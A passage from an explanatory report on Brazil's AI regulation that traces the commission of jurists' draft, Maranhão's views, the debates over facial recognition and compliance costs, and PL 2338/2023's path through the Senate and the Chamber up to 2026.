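Polla welcomes the return to existing law but finds the Senate's version less predictable than the commission's. The job applicant may now have to sue before she finds out whether she must prove fault, whereas under the commission's rule she would have known that she didn't need to if the recruitment system was high-risk.

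## The more detailed law that followed

Rodrigo Pacheco set up the commission of jurists in 2022. It wrote a complete alternative to PL 21/2020 and to the two Senate bills under discussion with it, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. The Senate put off deciding on PL 21/2020, the Chamber's ten-article bill, until it had something more detailed to consider.

### Maranhão on the commission

The commission worked from 30 March to 7 December 2022 under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, with law professor Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur. According to Senator Eduardo Gomes's report in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024), it held twelve public hearings with 54 speakers, received 103 written submissions and ran a two-day international seminar. The Chamber had consulted far less under urgency. The commission's final report ran to over 900 pages, and Pacheco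 used much of the commission's draft in a new bill, PL 2338/2023.

On 12 May 2022 Maranhão moderated the commission's panel on safety, accuracy, transparency, traceability and monitoring. Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022) contains the transcript. He described the measures under discussion as "sociotechnical", because they concern the people who build and run a system as well as its software. Accuracy, for example, means reducing both false positives and false negatives. In the supermarket's recruitment system, a false negative would be a good candidate the software rejects.

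Maranhão asked how a law could get companies to commit to such measures. He asked whether it should list them, and in how much detail, or leave them to self-regulatory bodies and sector authorities. He also asked whether one risk classification could cover the whole economy, or whether medicine, telecommunications and education each needed their own. He was speaking as a moderator, so his questions don't show his own views, but his 2021 article and the co-drafted amendments differed on these points.

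Diogo Cortiz, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, thought a general law had to stay broad because a requirement that works for image recognition may be impossible to meet in language processing. He didn't want AI rules to resemble building standards that fix the number of power sockets per square metre.

Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, of FGV's law school in São Paulo, argued that a bill based mainly on principles would be inadequate. He thought principles were too abstract to make developers invest quickly in tools that detect bias, and that a start-up would be tempted to spend the money on improving its product instead. He wanted a regulator to set levels of risk, including an unacceptable level. He also wanted companies to keep compulsory records of how they built and tested their systems, and to set up internal bodies such as ethics committees. Companies would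 give the regulator a detailed account of what they had done to prevent bad results, but only a general description of the system, to protect trade secrets.

Cortiz and Pacheco da Silva disagreed less than they appear to. A law can require a company to test for bias and keep the results without specifying which test to use, and Pacheco da Silva was happy for each sector to add its own requirements to a general list. Fernanda Viegas, a Google researcher and Harvard professor, also said regulation could improve documentation, because developers reuse data and models that come with almost no record of their limits.

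Nina da Hora, a computer scientist, pointed out that documentation written for specialists does little to help the public. She gave the example of a person who reads that facial recognition is safer than a password, then can't open the app because it doesn't recognise her. That person needs an explanation she can understand, which technical records don't provide.

### Risk and facial recognition

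Maranhão later said the commission had studied foreign proposals, mainly the European one, and chosen an approach in which riskier uses of AI face tighter restrictions. He was speaking in an interview that the University of São Paulo published and India Education Diary reposted in English as *Facial recognition is a controversial topic in a bill to regulate AI*.

He also explained that the draft doesn't spell out best practices because technology changes, and a practice written into statute today "may become irrelevant". He said the law should oblige organisations to commit to good practices for each risk, and sectors that use AI heavily should write their own codes of conduct. The co-drafted amendments similarly combine compulsory measures with industry codes.

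Facial recognition was one of the subjects the commission discussed most. Some foreign proposals would have banned it as an intolerable risk. According to Maranhão, the commission put only real-time use in public spaces in that category, because cameras could identify people under no suspicion and record where they went, which would amount to mass surveillance. Other uses, such as identifying a fugitive, could count as high-risk and remain lawful. The draft also let the police use continuous identification in public if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it in an individual criminal case.

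Maranhão said that facial recognition is less accurate for Black people and for women, and that Black people accounted for 80% of the errors when Brazilian states first used it to find wanted people. The science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) cites researchers at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, who found that 90% of the 151 people detained in 2019 on the basis of facial recognition cameras were Black. That figure is a share of detentions, not errors, so it doesn't show how often the cameras were wrong, but it does show that any wrongful detentions would mostly affect Black people.

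### The two texts compared

The table compares the text the Chamber passed with the draft in the commission's final report. The last column gives the nearest provision in the co-drafted amendments.

| Point | PL 21/2020 | Commission's draft | Co-drafted amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Mentions high risk without defining it | Bans excessive-risk uses and lists high-risk ones, which a regulator can update | High risk only, once a law or regulator designates it |
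| Duties | Mostly principles, with a loose duty to document | Risk assessment before launch, governance for all systems, and testing, logs, bias controls, human oversight and impact assessment for high-risk ones | Most of the high-risk duties, but no direct equivalent of human oversight |
| Rights of affected people | Information in three situations | Information, explanation, challenge, human review and correction of discriminatory bias | Openness when a system interacts with people |
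| Supervision | Sector bodies | A central authority that works with sector bodies | An unnamed control authority and a self-regulatory body |
| Penalties | None | Warnings, fines, suspension and other measures | None |

The amendments already covered much of the draft's list of duties, but little of what it says about rights and almost nothing of what it says about penalties. The overlap doesn't show that the amendments influenced the commission, because both texts resemble the European proposal, which Maranhão named as the commission's main model. He was also only one of the commission's members.

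The biggest practical difference between the amendments and the draft is probably that the draft listed high-risk uses, while the amendments left the list for later. The list included recruitment, so the supermarket chain would have had to assess its software and test it for bias as soon as the law took effect.

The rejected applicant could also have asked for an explanation, which the company would have had to give free of charge within 15 days, with one possible extension of the same length. She could have challenged the decision and asked for a person to review it. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, gave the commission an example of what happens without such a procedure. During the pandemic, an algorithm decided who received Brazil's emergency aid, with no human review or administrative appeal, so people it turned down went to the courts and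 overloaded them.

If the chain ignored its duties, the regulator could fine it up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per breach. A chain with revenue of R$1 billion would risk a fine of up to R$20 million. For a chain with revenue of R$5 billion, 2% would be R$100 million, so the R$50 million cap would apply.

### What detailed rules cost

A temporary Senate committee took over the bill in August 2023, with Gomes as its rapporteur. It was still working on the text on 2 July 2024, when it held a hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Several speakers thought the rules would hold back innovation.

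Jean Paul Neumann, speaking for Assespro, a federation of technology companies with about 3,000 members, predicted that governance could cost much more than the AI project itself for some systems. He said large companies could afford the specialists needed for an impact assessment, but small ones might stay out of high-risk fields and leave Brazil dependent on foreign suppliers. He also pointed out that most Brazilian developers build on models made by others, usually abroad, which makes it harder to decide who should be responsible for them. He preferred a law based on general principles because civil, consumer and data protection laws already covered many of the risks.

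Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, thought the text had improved a great deal, and he welcomed its separation of research from commercial use. But he doubted that its assessments suited systems that change daily. He understood the ten-year obligation in article 32 as a guarantee and asked which version of the system it would cover. Neumann described it as a duty to keep documentation, which would be much less of a burden, since storing old records is far easier than guaranteeing old software.

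Paula Guedes replied for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of digital rights groups. She cited the European Commission's impact study for its own AI law, which estimated that only 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk. By its estimate, companies in sectors that already had similar obligations would face almost no extra cost, and others an increase of 5% to 10%. She added that the Brazilian bill had a section on support for small companies and start-ups, and that the preliminary assessment only determined a system's level of risk and didn't stop anyone from developing it.

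This is a good answer to the claim that the bill would burden AI in general, but a weaker one for a small company whose only product is high-risk, because such a company gains nothing from the light rules on other systems. The European figures are also forecasts for a different law and market. Neither Neumann nor Guedes estimated what the Brazilian bill would cost a company.

There was better evidence that voluntary precautions had fallen short, at least in government. Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, which campaigns for open government, described its 2020 survey of AI tools in the public sector, mostly at federal level. For 56% of the tools, nobody had considered possible bias during development and use, and 47% had no measure of whether they worked. An agency that bought such a tool could have endorsed every principle in PL 21/2020 without discovering either omission.

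Marcos Ferrari, who represented telecommunications companies, made the best practical case for self-regulation. His industry could write a rule in about four months, while some agency regulations took more than two years to approve. That speed helps with technical details, but an industry code has little effect on companies that refuse to join.

### Maranhão's criticism of the new bill

Maranhão's complaint at the same hearing was about investment. He said he had pushed hard for the commission of jurists to include a chapter on promoting AI, without success. The Senate committee's first draft added eleven measures to encourage innovation, but only three remained in the version then under discussion, mainly regulatory sandboxes and support for small and medium-sized companies.

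He thought that wouldn't be enough for Brazil to compete in large AI models, which need heavy investment and good data. He wanted public money for big projects, partnerships between companies and public universities, and more flexible rules for government purchases of AI. He argued that Brazil could build models with data from its courts and public health system and run them on its clean energy. He also regretted that the new version no longer directed money to AI from the Fund for Diffuse Rights, which pays for projects in the public interest.

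Maranhão said that even the eleven measures were only guidelines. He wanted rules that would actually apply, or a deadline for the executive to write them. Here he applied a familiar objection to principle-based law to the government's duty to invest. The objection is also consistent with the innovation chapter in the co-drafted amendments.

Maranhão goes further in his slides for a 2024 Senate seminar, listing three "vices" inherited from the modern state. All are assumptions about how conduct becomes obligatory: that the state must intervene from outside, that it must impose expectations about how people should behave, and that it must do so to protect individual rights. He counters the first by pointing to other sources of binding rules, such as international contracts, certification schemes and the terms of use of digital platforms.

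He then describes PL 2338/2023 as the "traditional model". He says it imposes risk-management rules on suppliers and operators in every sector, justified by a list of rights for affected people and backed by the threat of sanctions. His alternative combines rules to promote innovation and remove obstacles to investment with voluntary private certification that the state validates. Companies that qualified would receive a "responsible AI" seal.

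The slides qualify the case for detailed legislation, at least as Maranhão saw it by 2024. The 2021 amendments also included seals and certifiers, but they made the governance measures compulsory for high-risk systems. The certification in the slides is voluntary, so it would give the job applicant little help if the supermarket chain didn't want a seal. However, Maranhão calls his proposal an alternative "or preparatory regulation" for the Brazilian market, so compulsory rules could still follow. The slides are too brief to show how he would deal with companies that chose not to seek certification.

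He asks how to get companies to commit to responsible practices, which is nearly the same question he put to the panel in 2022. The question is fair because a company can produce an impact assessment just to satisfy a regulator. But sanctions and certification can work together, and the slides contain no reason to choose between them.

### From the Senate to the Chamber

The text kept changing during 2024. Guedes welcomed the June version's restored list of high-risk uses, its ban on autonomous weapons, and the coordinating role it gave the national data protection authority. But she wanted credit scoring back on the list and objected to exceptions that would let the police use real-time facial recognition in public.

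The Senate approved PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that the bill drew nearly 200 amendments and that the parties reached an agreement before the committee voted. The approved text still classified systems by risk and gave each class its own rules. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) shows that the bill went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

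The Chamber set up a special committee in April, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). Of the speakers at the committee's public hearings from the second onwards, 33.1% came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). The main topics included the balance between innovation and regulation, data centres and fundamental rights.

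The detailed parts of the bill came under review again. Slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados list provisions to revise, including those on impact assessment, certification, a database and the division of supervisory work.

By May 2026 the federal government had added a companion bill to create the national system that would supervise AI, Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reported. The newspaper also warned that the main bill could undermine the legal certainty it was meant to provide if the Chamber left it unchanged.

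Lins (2026) reported on 9 June, in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, had delayed the vote. Motta said the Chamber was still drafting its text and needed to talk to the Senate first. An agreement with the Senate would matter because any changes the Chamber makes have to go back there.

In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to meet the electoral court's strict requirements for AI in the campaign. As of the latest confirmed information, Brazil still has no general AI law, almost five years after the Chamber passed PL 21/2020.
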